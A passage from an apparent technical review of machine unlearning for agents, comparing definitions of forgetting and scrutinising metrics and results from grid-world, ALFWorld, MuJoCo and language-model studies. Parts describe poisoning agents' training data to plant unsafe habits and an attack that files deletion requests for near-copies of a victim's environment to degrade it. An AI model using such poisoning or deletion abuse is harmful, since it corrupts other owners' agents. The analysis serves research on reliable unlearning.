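It also fails to match the reference agent. In the middle of the bottom row it goes up with probability 1, compared with ½ for the reference agent, so the divergence there is 1 × ln(1/½), or about 0.69. An observer could notice the difference, because the reference agent would miss the corner on 20 trips in a row only about 0.3% of the time.

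Other agents in the same grid get other combinations of verdicts.

| Agent | Does badly? | Matches the reference agent? | Avoids the corner? | Finishes by another route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never turns into the corner | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Picks freely among the short routes | No | Yes | No | Not in a quarter of trips |
| Moves at random | Yes | No | No | Almost always, given enough time |
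| Bumps into the bottom wall, then follows the old route | Barely | No | No | Yes, by exact match |

Exact match would wrongly count the wall-bumping agent as having forgotten. The agent still passes the house every time, but its list of actions is always one item longer than the recorded list. The measure in *Secure Forgetting* would also count it as having forgotten the whole grid, because that measure treats any increase in steps as success.

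No agent can satisfy all four definitions in this grid. An agent that matches the reference agent can't do badly if the reference agent does well, and can't always avoid the corner if the reference agent sometimes visits it.

### Which definition suits which purpose

For privacy, the reference agent is the best standard. In the grid, the agent should therefore keep visiting the corner in a quarter of its trips, because those visits no longer reveal anything it learned there. A resident who wants the agent to stay away altogether is asking for a ban, which can work against privacy. An instruction to avoid "cabinet 6" shows anyone who reads the agent's prompt which cabinet matters.

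An agent that has forgotten an outdated route should finish the job another way. Kurmanji and colleagues observe that when an owner removes old data to keep a model current, maintaining performance may matter most, and leftover traces of the data may not matter at all. If a place has closed, the agent must also avoid it. A reference agent would be a bad example for the delivery drone to follow, since a drone that had never learned about the coastal zone might fly through it. The drone's owner may need a second standard for the security risk, because a drone can avoid the zone and still store a detailed map of it.

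Avoidance is the safest choice for unsafe habits such as the poisoned microwave step, provided the owner bans the harmful step in the context where it occurs and not just one complete run. A reference agent would be enough if the habit came only from doctored examples, because an agent trained on clean examples would have no reason to start the microwave. It would not be enough if ordinary training produces the habit. The agents that pushed a box into a corner learned to do so from the reward itself, so a retrained agent would probably learn it too.

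Using poor performance as the standard for forgetting is dangerous when the agent must keep operating in an environment it has forgotten. When Ye and colleagues applied their unlearning methods to a simulated aircraft landing, collisions with obstacles tripled.

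## What does a simulator make measurable?

Each definition of forgetting needs a score. A simulator makes these scores easy to compute, but several can improve even when the agent has forgotten very little.

### What the experimenter controls

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) traces the variation between runs of the same test to three sources: the agent, the environment and the scoring procedure. A simulator can largely remove the variation that comes from the environment. For example, ALFWorld's rooms restart unchanged, so if an agent looks for a clock on the dresser before unlearning and in a drawer afterwards, the difference can't be due to the clock having moved.

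The agent still varies, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation in 60,000 runs of agents on software engineering tasks. An agent's score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run the researchers counted. Some variation remained even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

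Repeating a test helps distinguish real changes from noise. Shi and Wang run each task five times, while Ye and colleagues average 100 repetitions in *Reinforcement Unlearning*. Ye and colleagues report a variance below 10 for the average number of steps, or a standard deviation below about 3.2, so the rise from 19 to 56 steps in the forgotten grid is far too large to be noise.

In a grid, a program can also compute the shortest route from any cell, so the experimenter knows which moves were good. The tasks to forget also don't overlap with the tasks to retain. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) achieved a similar separation for language models by training them on questions about 200 invented authors, whom no model could have read about elsewhere. Likewise, an agent trained only in grids can have learned a particular layout only from that grid. A language-model agent is a harder case,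 since it may know from its general training that alarm clocks often stand on dressers. Tasks that don't overlap can also share skills. For example, the agent uses the same "take" command to clean a knife and to heat a mug.

Finally, a small world makes it practical to train a reference agent that has never seen the grid to be forgotten. Ye and colleagues retrained an agent from scratch without one of the 20 grids in about 199 seconds, compared with about 19 seconds for their unlearning method. They could give both agents the same network, training procedure and 19 remaining grids.

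### One success in five attempts

In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye and colleagues measure forgetting with two scores. Unlearning efficacy is the share of targets that the agent forgets within five attempts. Unlearn@1 is the share it forgets on the first attempt, which matters to the owner because each attempt costs money.

In one ALFWorld test, an agent that received worked examples instead of explicit instructions had an unlearning efficacy of 1 for trajectories, but an Unlearn@1 of only 0.34. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.66⁵), but all five would succeed only about 0.5% of the time (0.34⁵). The owner of a robot that should stay away from the medication cabinet needs something closer to the all-five figure, because a single visit may reveal the secret. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends considering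 both kinds of score, one optimistic and one pessimistic.

The same style of prompt led to a different pattern in the treasure grid. There the agent forgot a cell at the first attempt in 73% of cases and within five attempts in 76%. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99.9%. Most of the targets that failed once must therefore have failed every time, and an owner would gain little by trying again.

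### More steps than before

For a whole grid, *Secure Forgetting* counts any increase in steps as success, which is lenient. Even if an unlearning request had no effect, random variation would make the second run longer about half the time. If one success in five attempts is enough, such a request would pass about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

The increases were much larger than chance would produce, since the average roughly tripled with the best prompts. But all nine combinations of prompt style and language model received a perfect score, even though some raised the average to only about 50 steps and others to nearly 60, so the score couldn't rank them. In three of the nine, the average also rose slightly in the other grids, so by the same rule the agent would count as having forgotten those grids too.

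The number of steps is more informative than this pass mark, especially when compared with the shortest possible route. After agents forgot a single cell, their average rose from about 20 steps to about 22. This fits a small detour, because in an open grid an agent can usually get around one cell with two extra steps or none. Hesitating or bumping into a wall could also produce the same average, and only someone with the log of the agent's moves could tell the difference.

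### How often an agent repeats itself

Before any unlearning, only 33.9% of runs on Shi and Wang's cleaning tasks exactly matched the recorded trajectory, even though the agent, tasks and rooms were unchanged. Shi and Wang call this natural variability. Small chances of divergence add up over a run. An agent with a five-in-six chance of picking the recorded command at each step would reproduce a six-step sequence only about a third of the time.

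Runs naturally vary much more on some types of task than on others. The last column of this table gives the chance that five runs would all differ from the recorded one if nobody had tried to make the agent forget anything.

| Task type | Exact match before unlearning | Chance of no match in five runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean and place | 33.9% | 13% |
| Pick and place | 32.8% | 14% |
| Heat and place | 26.6% | 21% |
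| Cool and place | 19.7% | 33% |
| Pick two and place | 10.7% | 57% |
| Examine in light | 5.5% | 75% |

The calculation assumes that all tasks of one type are equally easy to repeat. Some are surely easier than others, so the true chances are somewhat higher than calculated. Five runs without a match are therefore almost no evidence that the agent has forgotten a task such as examining a book under a lamp.

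Shi and Wang report how far an agent's performance falls from its original level, but some of that fall can come from further training alone. As a control, they trained one agent further on only the retained tasks, with no signal to forget. Its exact match still fell from 33.9% to 23.4% on the cleaning tasks and from 26.6% to 13.5% on the heating tasks. Shi and Wang conclude that ordinary training barely makes an agent forget, but the drop on the heating tasks was more than half as large as the drop from their own unlearning method. The fairest baseline is therefore an agent that has had the same amount of further training, rather than the original agent.

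Exact match is only meaningful alongside the success rate on the same tasks, because a broken agent also gets a low exact match score. Two of the methods that Shi and Wang tested left the agent able to complete only about 1% of the cleaning tasks, and its exact match also fell below 1%. Most of the recorded runs were successful, and the same commands have the same results in an unchanged room, so an agent that can't do the tasks can't repeat the successful runs.

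### The empty drawer

The alarm-clock runs show how exact match can fail even when the agent works well. In the run that Shi and Wang present as the result of unlearning, the agent opens the empty drawer and then issues the same four commands as before, in the same order. (The heading above one of the logs swaps the two runs, but the accompanying text gives this order.)

The agent only looks in a drawer before repeating the whole trajectory, but that extra step makes exact match zero, so the run counts as forgotten. If the original trajectory had contained the poisoned microwave step, that step could have survived in the same way.

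Another measure is the share of recorded commands that reappear in the same order. Here it is four out of four, which seems to describe the run better. But if the room has only one clock, every successful run must contain those four commands, so the score can't fall unless the agent fails. The agent could still lose its readiness to try the dresser first, but one run isn't enough to establish that, because an agent that had forgotten nothing might also have started with a drawer.

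### A language model as judge

For their other measure of forgetting, Shi and Wang use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. It receives the task and the two lists of commands, and rates the similarity of the strategies from 0 to 1. They prompt it to consider where the agent searched, what kinds of action it took and in what order, and how long it explored, and to tolerate differences in wording and small changes of order.

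Similarity is less sensitive to incidental variation than exact match. Average similarity on cleaning tasks was 83.0% both before unlearning and after the control training that reduced exact match by ten points, which suggests that the agent changed details of its runs but kept its general approach.

However, the judge's scores have no natural zero. Any two successful cleaning runs involve finding an object, washing it and putting it away, so they will look fairly similar even if the agent has dropped the behaviour the owner objected to. The judge is also given only the commands, without the agent's observations, and "open drawer 3" doesn't show whether the agent found anything there. Because the judge is a language model, its ratings may vary, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the simulator had removed.

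### The truth ratio, worked through

An agent may stop taking its old route while still assigning it a high probability. To detect this, *Reinforcement Unlearning* adapts the truth ratio from *TOFU*, by Maini and colleagues. They noticed that a language model may stop reciting a forgotten answer but still assign it a higher probability than false ones. The truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the true one.

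Ye and colleagues replace answers with moves and add up the probabilities along a path:

R = Σ (average probability of the wrong moves) / Σ (probability of the correct move)

The correct move is the one that brings the agent closest to its target. A low ratio means the agent strongly favours correct moves, and a ratio of 1 means it favours them no more than wrong ones.

Suppose the target is three moves away, and only one of the four possible moves is correct at each step. A trained agent makes the correct move with probability 0.97, then 0.91, then 0.79. The three wrong moves share the remaining probability, so they average 0.01 each at the first step, 0.03 at the second and 0.07 at the third. The table compares this agent with an aimless one.

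| Moves counted | Trained agent: correct / average wrong | Trained agent: ratio so far | Aimless agent: correct / average wrong | Aimless agent: ratio so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.50 |
| First two | 0.91 / 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.79 / 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 1.00 |

Over the whole path, the trained agent's ratio is (0.01 + 0.03 + 0.07) / (0.97 + 0.91 + 0.79) = 0.11 / 2.67, or about 0.04.

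The definition is awkward in an open grid, where two moves are often equally good. If the experimenter counts only one of them as correct, an agent that picks each half the time gets a ratio of (0.5/3) / 0.5, or 0.33, although it never makes a bad move.

Ye and colleagues then compare the unlearned agent's running ratios with those of a reference agent by means of a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In other words, for every possible threshold it compares the shares of the two agents' values that lie below it. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the formula that converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of values came from the same distribution:

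p = 2 Σ (−1)ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−2k²D² × nm/(n + m)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here n and m are the sizes of the two sets. When m = n, p is roughly 2 exp(−nD²) (*Temper-Then-Tilt*, 2026). Ye and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality" and treat a high value as strong forgetting.

With this approximation, the p-value depends strongly on the length of the path. In the example, all the trained agent's ratios lie below all the aimless agent's, so D is 1, its maximum. Yet with only three values each, p is about 0.10, which is not usually considered significant. For a gap of 0.5, p is about 0.16 on a path of 10 steps and 0.0001 on a path of 40. A short path can therefore make two very different agents look alike. A high p-value means only that the test didn't find a difference, not that the agents are the same. The test also assumes independent values, but each running ratio includes all the earlier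 steps.

Forget quality also depends on which agent is used as the reference. The agent retrained without the forgotten grid still did well there, so its truth ratio should be low, like the original agent's. Against this reference, an agent would have high forget quality before unlearning, and its forget quality would fall if unlearning made it aimless. Ye and colleagues instead report higher forget quality after unlearning. They probably used their second baseline, the agent trained to fail in that grid, although their description doesn't make this clear. If so, a high score means that the unlearned agent fails in a similar way to that baseline.

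Tests on language models are another reason for caution. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model forget 1% of the *TOFU* data. They measured forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, so values nearer zero are better. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced word for word answers it was supposed to have forgotten. When they scored the model on the original answers instead of paraphrases, forget quality dropped to −31.05.

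Cho and colleagues propose drawing samples from both models and measuring the probability each model assigns to the other's samples. In a grid, an experimenter could do this exactly, since every move's probability is available. The comparison would heavily penalise outright bans. In the 3×3 grid, the reference agent sometimes turns into the forgotten corner and the unlearned agent never does, so the distance would be infinite even though both arrive in four moves.

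### Damage to the retained tasks

The usual check for over-unlearning is the success rate on retained tasks. In the treasure grid, Ye and colleagues report a success rate of 1.0 before and after every kind of unlearning, and conclude that the agents kept their other abilities. But the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a loss. An agent that wanders for 58 steps before it collects the last treasure scores the same as one that needs 20. Step counts are a better check here, and in the other grids they stayed close to their values from before unlearning.

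In ALFWorld, the agents sometimes fail, so the success rate can move in both directions. When an agent based on GPT-4o-mini forgot one object, its success rate went from 0.95 to 0.93. With about 134 tasks, this is a difference of two or three tasks. The standard error of a success rate p over n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% margin is about 1.96 times as wide:

for 0.95: 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 134) ≈ 0.037

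for 0.93: 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 134) ≈ 0.043

Each rate is therefore uncertain by about four percentage points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the margin for the difference is √(0.037² + 0.043²), or nearly six points. The true effect could be anything from a loss of almost eight points to a gain of almost four. To detect a two-point loss four times out of five, an experimenter would need about 2,200 independent runs before unlearning and the same number afterwards.

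It is better to compare the same tasks before and after the agent is made to forget, because this removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. But if the agent failed three tasks it had previously passed and passed none it had previously failed, chance would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time. It would have to lose six tasks and gain none for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

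Running each task several times adds less precision than the same number of independent runs would. Before unlearning, the agent in Shi and Wang's mixed setting completed 82% of its 500 runs, five on each of 100 target tasks. If all 500 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points. If the five runs of each task always had the same outcome, it would be 7.5 points, the same as for 100 runs. The actual margin is somewhere between these two figures.

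The results in *Secure Forgetting* are stronger evidence together than individually. Ye and colleagues tested three language models on four kinds of forget target in ALFWorld, using instructions in ordinary English. The success rate fell in all twelve cases, by between one and five points. If unlearning did no damage and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all twelve would fall only about once in 4,000 times. The agents probably lost a little of what they should have kept, about two points on average.

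## What did tests show for agents trained by reward?

The main tests on agents trained by reward come from *Reinforcement Unlearning*, in which Ye and colleagues try two ways to make an agent forget one of its 20 environments. Decremental learning directly changes the agent's value estimates in that environment. Environment poisoning trains the agent in a falsified version of it. Both methods aim to make the agent perform badly in the forgotten environment and as well as before in the other 19.

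### Decremental learning

The agent first explores the environment it is supposed to forget, choosing among its four moves with equal probability. It doesn't use its trained policy, because a competent agent would reach the destination quickly and see little of the grid. Each step adds a record of the situation, the move, the reward and the next situation.

Ye and colleagues then fine-tune the agent on these records, which means training it a little further from where it stands. The loss, the quantity that this training reduces, is

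L = E[‖Q_π′(s)‖∞] for states s in the forgotten environment

 + E[‖Q_π′(s) − Q_π(s)‖∞] for states s elsewhere,

where E stands for an average. The loss simply adds up the two goals in their definition of forgetting, as a forgetting term and a retention term.

Suppose the agent's four estimates in a forgotten cell are −20, −24, −31 and −60. The forgetting term is 60, the largest absolute value. An update that cuts this term by 5 but shifts an estimate in a retained cell by 4 still lowers the total loss, so training can do some damage to what the agent should keep. The retention term is also zero at the start, when the old and new policies are the same, and takes effect only after the retained estimates have drifted. Ye and colleagues mention this delay as one cause of over-unlearning. They also can't check every state in 19 environments, so they compute the retention term on an evenly drawn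 sample of states.

As a side effect of using the largest value, training raises the −60 estimate first, so the worst move is the first to look better. If the four estimates could change independently, the agent would keep choosing its best move until the estimates for the other three had risen to −20.

### Environment poisoning

The poisoning method changes what the agent experiences without changing the loss. When the agent makes a move, the program shows it a false next situation. For example, it might show an obstacle that isn't there or shift the destination.

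This works because the agent values a move partly by where it leads. Suppose a step to the right loses 1 point and leads to a cell from which the agent expects to score −5. With γ = 0.9, training sets the value of that step to −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5. If the program instead shows the agent a cell from which it expects to score −30, the value becomes −1 + 0.9 × (−30) = −28. The agent then prefers a step up, worth −8, and leaves the correct route.

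A second learner decides which falsehoods to introduce. It treats the agent's current policy as its own "state" and each alteration of the environment as an "action". The procedure repeats three steps:

1. The second learner alters the environment's transitions. It usually picks the alteration it values most, but tries another one 10% to 20% of the time.
2. The agent retrains in the altered environment.
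3. The second learner receives a reward and updates its strategy.

The reward in round i is

R_i = λ₁ Δ(π_i(s_i) ‖ π′(s_i)) + λ₂ Σ_s Σ_a π_i(s, a) r(s, a).

Here Δ measures how much the agent's choice of moves in the forgotten environment has changed, for instance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The double sum adds up the agent's expected rewards r over sampled states s in the other environments. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two parts.

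This formula rewards the second learner for changing the agent's behaviour in the forgotten environment, whether or not the agent performs worse. If the agent is already close to optimal, most changes will make it worse. But open grids have many equally short routes, so the second learner could earn a high reward by switching the agent from one to another.

Ye and colleagues argue that poisoning avoids over-unlearning because the agent learns something new instead of losing something old. They also argue that it doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills, because it changes only the transitions and leaves the kinds of state, move and reward the same. That second argument is weak because the transitions determine which states the agent encounters and how often, so tests are needed to show whether the agent keeps its old skills.

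### Results in grids, homes and mazes

The agent in these tests is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each move. Ye and colleagues also tried two other standard algorithms, but agents trained with them earned less reward and needed more steps. Fine-tuning used about a tenth of the experience that retraining from scratch would need.

Decremental learning caused the decline described earlier, in which the agent took about 56 steps in the forgotten grid instead of 19, and poisoning had a similar effect. The agent also lost about twice as many points per step, 4.9 instead of 2.3. A longer route alone wouldn't explain that, so it probably also bumped into more obstacles.

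An agent that moves at random, and stays put when it hits the outer wall, needs about 600 steps on average to cross an empty 10×10 grid from corner to corner. The shortest route takes 18 steps, which would fit the 19 the agent needed before unlearning. If the forgotten grid was roughly that size, and the program didn't cut long episodes short, an agent that arrives in 56 steps has kept much of its ability to find the goal.

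In the retained grids, the average reward stayed between 25.075 and 25.175 throughout unlearning. In VirtualHome and MazeExplorer, where the agent works from images, both methods again increased the number of steps and reduced the reward in the forgotten environment. The methods therefore don't depend on the ten-number summary that the agent receives in the grid. The VirtualHome test was only a navigation task, so it doesn't show whether either method could remove a household habit.

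The drop in reward grew as Ye and colleagues enlarged the grid from 5×5 to 15×15. They say that unlearning is harder in a larger grid, but the size of the drop doesn't show this, because a disoriented agent loses more reward in a larger grid even if it has forgotten the same amount. A random walker takes about 107 steps on average to get from one corner of a 5×5 grid to the opposite corner, and about 1,600 in a 15×15 grid, while the shortest route only grows from 8 steps to 28.

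Adding obstacles had a less regular effect. On a 10×10 grid, decremental learning did more damage with 15 obstacles than with 10, but 20 made little further difference, while the effect of poisoning hardly changed. Ye and colleagues recommend poisoning for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving because its effects are more predictable. In their aircraft-landing simulation, however, collisions tripled under both methods.

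The researchers also tested environments whose layout changes over time. They treated a changing grid as a series of five fixed versions and made the agent forget all five, with results much like those for a single grid. This test covers layouts that the owner can list, but it doesn't show how the agent would behave if the layout changed to a sixth version after the unlearning. In another test, they added a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to the probability of one move during both training and unlearning, which made no significant difference.

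Forgetting ten grids out of a hundred took 65 seconds with decremental learning and 74 seconds with poisoning, compared with 746 seconds for retraining from scratch.

### Damage to neighbouring environments

Decremental learning noticeably changed the agent's performance in two retained grids, 18 and 19, while poisoning barely changed it in either. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of over-unlearning. Since the average over all retained grids changed by no more than 0.1, the losses must have been small or offset by gains in other grids.

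The film-recommendation test gives a less clear picture of which method does less damage.

| | Forgotten user: accuracy | Forgotten user: reward | Other users: accuracy | Other users: reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 92.07% | 41.42 | 91.52% | 39.90 |
| Decremental learning | 68.63% | 20.03 | 90.89% | 38.82 |
| Poisoning | 64.41% | 18.25 | 91.43% | 37.17 |

Poisoning preserved the other users' accuracy better but reduced their reward more. Ye and colleagues also say that the recommendations for the forgotten user became random. The network only decides whether to recommend a given film, so random guesses would be right about half the time if both answers were equally common. Accuracy for the forgotten user was 64% to 69%, so the system had probably kept some information about that user's tastes, or about tastes that many users share.

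An attacker can cause over-unlearning by requesting the deletion of an environment that resembles a victim's. *Data Duplication*, a later study by the same group, tested a version in which the attacker first adds a copy of the victim's environment to the training set, for instance through a public library of simulated environments. The later deletion request looks legitimate because the attacker contributed the copy.

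An owner could easily spot an exact copy of the environment, so the attacker trains a program to generate near-copies by altering individual cells. In a good near-copy, a trained agent earns about the same total reward as in the original, but the transitions are different. The attacker therefore needs close access to the victim's environment, as an insider might have.

The table gives the agent's average reward in grid worlds. The rewards are on a different scale from those in the earlier tests.

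| | Attacker's grid | Victim's grid | Retained grids on average | New grid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 53.42 | 53.55 | 53.91 | 48.35 |
| Decremental, exact copy | 41.38 | 42.21 | 52.72 | 43.36 |
| Decremental, near-copy | 43.62 | 47.55 | 53.66 | 43.16 |
| Poisoning, exact copy | 40.25 | 41.45 | 52.63 | 44.95 |
| Poisoning, near-copy | 42.14 | 48.67 | 53.51 | 45.32 |
| Retraining without the attacker's grid | 52.05 | 51.53 | 52.45 | 44.13 |

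When the attacker used an exact copy of the victim's grid, the victim lost 11 to 12 points, as much as the attacker's own grid lost. With a near-copy, the victim lost 5 or 6 points, while the retained grids lost less than half a point on average. Poisoning was no safer than decremental learning against exact copies and only slightly safer against near-copies, although it is supposed to avoid over-unlearning.

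The obvious countermeasures make matters worse. If the owner detects the duplicate perfectly and makes the agent forget both grids, the agent's reward in the victim's grid falls to about 43 with decremental learning and 42 with poisoning, which is what the attacker wanted. Removing the victim's grid from the training set and unlearning the attacker's has nearly the same result. The owner can protect the victim by refusing the request, but that may deny deletion to someone with a real right to it.

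Retraining from scratch resists the attack, but the agent still does well in the attacker's grid, so the attacker can accuse the owner of not having deleted anything. The owner would find this hard to refute if people took poor performance as the sign of forgetting.

The same experiments provide a second test of how an agent behaves in a grid it never trained on. A deep Q-network retrained without either copy still earned about 51 points in both grids, compared with 43 or 44 for agents that had unlearned. This agrees with the earlier finding that agents trained elsewhere cope well. With DDPG, which generalised less well here, the agent retrained without either copy earned only 41 to 43 points, and the unlearned agents earned 40 to 41. The difference between the two definitions of forgetting, "does badly" and "behaves as if it had never been there", therefore depends on how well the agent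 generalises, and can be very small when it generalises poorly.

### Forgetting a single run

To make an agent forget a single trajectory, Ye and colleagues lower its value estimates along that trajectory and try to keep its other estimates unchanged. If the agent values the next step on its old route at −20 and another step at −22, lowering the first estimate to −30 is enough to make it leave that route. In the test with whole environments, training instead pushed the estimates towards zero. Pushing negative estimates towards zero here would have made the old route more attractive.

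The printed loss for this test omits the absolute-value bars around the change in the other estimates. As written, it would train the agent to lower every estimate in the grid, so the omission is presumably a misprint. After unlearning, the agent earned less along the forgotten trajectory and still did well on the others.

Gong and colleagues developed TrajDeleter for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't explore. The usual form of environment poisoning can't be used on these agents, because there is no live environment to tamper with. They tested TrajDeleter in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The agent receives 11 or 17 numbers describing the positions and speeds of the body's parts, and it sets 3 or 6 continuous controls. None of the tests involves a grid or a household. The task is to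 move forward as fast as possible, so there are no places to avoid.

TrajDeleter works in two phases. In the forgetting phase, which lasts 8,000 training steps, the policy changes so as to increase

E[Q(s, π′(s))] over retained trajectories − λ E[Q(s, π′(s))] over forgotten ones,

with λ set to 1. In other words, the agent should expect a high return in situations from the runs it keeps and a low return in situations from the runs it forgets. The second phase, called convergence training, lasts 2,000 steps and pulls the value estimates on the retained runs back towards those of the original agent. The whole process took a little over three minutes, against more than three hours for retraining.

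The team tried to make agents forget 1% or 5% of their training runs. An auditing program then compared the unlearned agent's value estimates along each of these runs with those of five agents that had received extra training on the full data. A run counted as forgotten if the unlearned agent's estimates were a clear outlier. The table shows the share of runs that still had a detectable influence.

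| | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining from scratch | 2.7% | 0.55% | 1.9% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.35% | 0.45% | 9.45% |
| Fine-tuning with random rewards on the targets | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the retained runs only | 73.8% | 44.2% | 60.1% |

Gong and colleagues therefore report that TrajDeleter removed 92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5% of the targets. But the auditor measures the same quantity that the forgetting phase lowers, which gives TrajDeleter an advantage over methods that don't act on value estimates directly. In some settings it scored better than retraining. For one type of hopper agent, the auditor found traces of 7% to 10% of the runs after retraining without them, but none after TrajDeleter. The better score can't mean that TrajDeleter made the agent forget more, because the retrained agent never had the data. The auditor also misses about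 a fifth of the runs that are still in the training set.

TrajDeleter's overall averages hide a much worse result with one of the six training algorithms tested. With five of them, no more than 1.3% of the targets remained detectable. With the sixth, PLAS-P, 40% to 61% remained detectable for the hopper and walker. Gong and colleagues suggest that this is because the auditor often fails to recognise training runs of PLAS-P agents. But that would produce too few detections rather than too many, so it is more likely that TrajDeleter itself failed on these agents.

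The second phase affects performance but hardly affects forgetting. Without it, the hopper's return was about 1,300 points lower on average, a large drop from original returns of between 2,500 and 3,600. The half-cheetah did slightly better without it. With both phases, the unlearned agents' returns differed from retrained agents' returns by only 1% to 2% on average.

A poisoning test gives better evidence because it doesn't rely on the auditor. The team tampered with the actions in a small share of the training runs, which cut the hopper's average return from 3,357 to 2,114. After TrajDeleter removed the tampered runs, the return was 3,360. The owner's aim in this case is to undo the harm, and the recovered return shows directly that this happened. Performance can't confirm that a privacy request has been met, because an agent that moves as well as before may still have traces of the deleted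 runs.

### When the agent's knowledge fits in a table

In a small enough grid, the agent can use a table instead of a neural network. The table holds one value for every combination of situation and move, so an owner can edit individual entries. In *Selective Amnesia*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) use this to remove one observation, which is an item of information the agent receives.

One of their tests takes place in a 3×3 grid with a token and an exit. The agent observes its position and a flag that shows whether it has already collected the token. To make it forget the flag, they follow the agent's recorded trajectories and edit the table in three stages:

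1. Wherever the flag has changed from its starting value, they overwrite the entry with the one for the same position and an unchanged flag.
2. They work backwards to the start of the trajectory and recalculate each earlier entry as the reward plus γ times the next entry.
3. They apply the usual learning rule to the same trajectories, so that the agent again picks the best move according to the corrected table.

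The second stage is necessary because earlier entries were calculated from later ones. Suppose each step loses the agent 1 point, γ is 0.9, and the overwriting changes an entry from 10 to 6. The entry one step earlier was −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and has to become −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. The one before that has to fall from 6.2 to about 3.

Yang and colleagues then compared the agent with one trained from scratch without the observation, counting how often the two chose the same move. The two agents did so every time in the token grid and in a corridor of six positions, where the agent must fetch a key at the left end and open a door at the right. In the corridor, the agent forgot its position but could still succeed by going left until it had the key, then right.

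Agreement with the retrained policy was lower in CliffWalking, a grid with a dangerous edge, averaging 85.76% over ten agents. The team gave the agent an extra indicator and an incentive to pass through a certain waypoint on its way to the goal, then removed the indicator. Some of the disagreements may be harmless. In the token grid, for example, the direct way out (20 points for the exit minus two steps) and a detour to the token (20 for the exit plus 2 for the token minus four steps) can both earn 18 points, so two equally good agents could choose different routes. But one wrong move beside a cliff can send the agent over the edge, and an agreement rate counts that the same as a choice between equally good routes.

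This study comes closest to the retraining ideal because it tries to match a reference agent's moves and checks the result against such an agent. Yang and colleagues present the approach as suitable for neural networks too, but all three tests use tables.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora also work with tables, and they prove that their method deletes a user's episode exactly. They point out that Ye and colleagues offer no such guarantee. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's learner adds random noise to its counts of what happened in each situation, so that one user can change the probability of any outcome by at most a small number ρ. The learner can therefore usually keep its existing results after a deletion instead of retraining. The expected computation per deletion is ρ√(ln T) times that of full retraining, where T is the number of episodes. With ρ = 0.01 and a million episodes, this is about 4%.

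The price is slower learning, because the noise obscures what the agent needs to learn. For S situations, A moves and episodes of H steps, the reward lost during learning is at most of the order of

H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 S²A/ρ.

In a 10×10 grid with four moves, 50 steps per episode and ρ = 0.01, the last term alone is about 70 billion. An agent can lose at most 50 points per episode on their scale, so the guarantee is not useful until after more than a billion episodes. This is a worst-case limit, and a real learner might do far better. But they also prove that any learner with this kind of stability must, in the worst case, lose at least on the order of SAH/ρ. Here, that is 2 million points, or the maximum reward from 40,000 episodes.

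### Planning the removal before training

An owner who knows in advance which behaviour they may need to remove can train the network to keep that behaviour in one part of it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested this in a grid world before most of the studies above appeared. They used rewards to train an agent to visit two kinds of square, Diamond and Ghost, and wanted to be able to remove its tendency to visit the Ghost squares.

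A neural network normally learns from each example by adjusting all the weights that contributed to its output. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments. When an example is labelled "Ghost", only the weights in a designated Ghost module change, although the whole network still helps choose the move. After training, Cloud and colleagues deleted the Ghost module, which steered the agent towards the Diamond squares.

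The method worked even with labels on as little as 1% of the training data. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once labelled examples have trained one module to produce a behaviour, unlabelled examples of the same behaviour tend to use and strengthen that module too. They saw a similar effect in a language model. When they confined the word "California" to one part of the network, they found related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" there as well.

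The agent could also detect whether an episode had a label. An agent trained only on its visible behaviour might therefore avoid Ghost squares in labelled episodes and visit them in unlabelled ones. Gradient routing still produced steerable agents, and it did better than methods that supervised only behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues want a network to lack the mechanism for a behaviour, not just perform it badly. This is a stricter standard than the definition in *Reinforcement Unlearning*. But their method requires the owner to choose what to remove before training starts, so it suits a foreseeable category, such as visits to a certain kind of place. It can't help with an agent already trained in the ordinary way, or with a request to forget one particular route that nobody labelled beforehand.

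## Can instructions make a language-model agent forget?

All the methods in the last section need access to the agent's value estimates or network weights, which an owner who uses a language model through an online service doesn't have. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye and colleagues offer a method for this owner. The owner deletes the relevant entries from the agent's memory file, then adds an instruction to its prompt so that the agent avoids the forgotten thing and doesn't learn it again.

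### Deleting the records

To make the agent forget a cabinet, the owner removes the entries about that cabinet from the memory file. The file holds raw records of past episodes and feedback that a language model has written about them.

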